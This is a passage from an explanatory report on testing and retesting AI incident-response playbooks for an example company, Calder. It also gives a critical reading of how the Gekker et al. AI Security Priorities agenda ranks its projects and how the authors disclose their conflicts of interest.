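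The draft is guidance, so a company can't pass or fail it. According to Mondaq, it gives each outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3 and recommends including key suppliers in incident planning and response. Calder could use the priorities to decide what to test first, then set its own limits. It could easily test supplier involvement by ringing the vendor's duty officer on a Sunday, without warning, and asking for the logs of one request.

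Of the three methods, only a demonstration shows the response itself, so it should decide the essential rows of the scorecard. It is also the narrowest method, because a passed drill covers one task on one version of the system. Calder could therefore use a questionnaire to look for gaps across the company, ask for certificates from suppliers it can't test, and keep drills and live tests for the seven essential tasks.

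### Whether exercises improve the real response

Exercises clearly find faults, as the fourth server shows, but that doesn't prove that people who have practised handle a real attack better. Heath Renfrow of Fenix24 told SC Media that a plan nobody has exercised against realistic scenarios is "little more than documentation". He draws on hundreds of destructive attacks, but his sample is skewed. A company that handled its attack well may never have called for outside help, so he would rarely see what a practised team can do alone.

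There are three ways to study whether exercises prepare teams for real attacks, and each has a flaw. Researchers could compare companies that run exercises with companies that don't and see whose breaches cost less. But companies that pay for exercises probably also have better logs, more staff and newer equipment, any of which could explain the difference. Researchers could instead test one team before and after a year of practice. The team would almost certainly improve, though perhaps only at exercises. The fairest method is to choose at random which teams practise, but real attacks are too rare and too varied to compare the teams by, so researchers would have to use a surprise test instead.

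Calder could run a small version of such an experiment with its eight engineers. Four, chosen by lot, would practise the rollback for a month while the other four practised revoking keys, and then all eight would face an unannounced rollback. If the four who practised it pass and the other four fail, luck is an unlikely explanation, because chance alone would divide four passes and four failures that way only once in 70 times. But if three of the first group and one of the second pass, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the first group's favour 24% of the time. An experiment this small can detect only a very large effect, so several companies would have to pool their results to detect a moderate one. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's workshop recommended common formats for documenting and reporting incidents.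 The same formats would make exercise results easier to pool.

### The AI Security Priorities agenda

The lack of tested playbooks is one of the problems on the July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues. They held five scoping interviews, having invited 30 people, and drew up about 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society then added to the list at a workshop and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort required, and two researchers searched public sources for existing work. The team combined the results in a formula:

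cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Incident response playbooks rank third on the published list for cost-effectiveness, although their score of 1.00 was the fourth highest. The list leaves out protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies, which scored 1.74, because they already appear among the ten most important priorities.

The playbooks' ranking is sensitive to a single expert's rating. Before averaging, the team converted the ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts for ten times as much as a 4. Playbooks averaged 11.5 for importance, which is possible only if at least one expert gave a 5. If that expert had given a 4, the average would have dropped by at least 6.4 points and the cost-effectiveness score would have fallen to about 0.44, below tenth place on the published list. The experts disagreed less about playbooks than about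 most projects, but they mostly agreed that playbooks were moderately important. Of the 20 projects whose scores appear in the appendix, only one rated lower for importance.

The count of existing efforts is another weak point. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't capture confidential work, and companies rarely publish their playbooks, so this project's count is probably too low and its score too high.

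The agenda's proposals are more useful than its ranking. Gekker and colleagues want separate playbooks for model providers, the companies that deploy models, and regulators, and they want empirical studies and operational exercises to validate these before companies adopt them widely. They also propose collecting data on real AI incidents, which researchers could use to check the playbooks. CoSAI's sample playbooks would be good candidates for such exercises, because an exercise would expose gaps such as the missing training freeze within an hour.

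Three of the researchers, including Gekker, work for Irregular, which sells attack tests and audits, and two of the three own part of the company. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The disclosure lists specifications for attack testing, audit protocols and security standards among the recommendations that could increase Irregular's sales, but it doesn't mention playbooks. A fourth researcher co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The research institute RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to check whether the method favoured anyone with an interest. This is a reasonable precaution, but it can't remove the influence of the people who chose whom to invite.

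### When to test again

After each change, Calder can repeat the tests whose results that change might have invalidated. It releases a model every week, so it can't repeat every test each time.

| Change | What to repeat | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly model | The automatic rollback on one server, and a check that the logs name the new version | Before release |
| New base model or training code | The full rollback, the tracing drill and every attack that has worked before | Before release |
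| New vendor or contract | The call to the duty officer, a request for logs, and disconnection | Before customers depend on it |
| New gateway | Key revocation, off switches and the reconstruction of one request | Before the switch |
| New commander, deputy or on-call engineer | That person's essential tasks, from their own account | Before their first shift |
| Real incident | The same attack, and every step that failed or that somebody improvised | Within a month of the repair |

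The first two rows depend on what counts as a major update, which ETSI leaves to the company. Calder could treat a week's new transcripts as routine and anything that changes the starting weights, the file format or the training code as major. Calder has to put the distinction in writing, because an engineer with a deadline will be tempted to call every change routine.

Staff changes will trigger retests more often than most managers expect. If 12 people have named roles in the response and each has a 10% chance of leaving within six months, there is a 72% chance that at least one will leave. Retesting only the newcomer keeps the extra work manageable.

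A real incident can also replace a drill. If somebody stole a key in May and the logs show that the team disabled it in nine minutes, Calder can enter that result in the scorecard's row for stolen keys, where it counts until the gateway changes.

Results should expire after six months even if nobody has reported a change, because a vendor can update the model behind an API without telling its customers, and somebody may delete a package that only an old model needs. When a result expires or a change invalidates it, the scorecard should change that row from pass to unproven. If the task is essential, the manager then has to decide whether to delay any planned change until the team can retest. For example, if Calder plans to replace its gateway on a Friday but can't test key revocation until Monday, it should keep the old gateway over the weekend.
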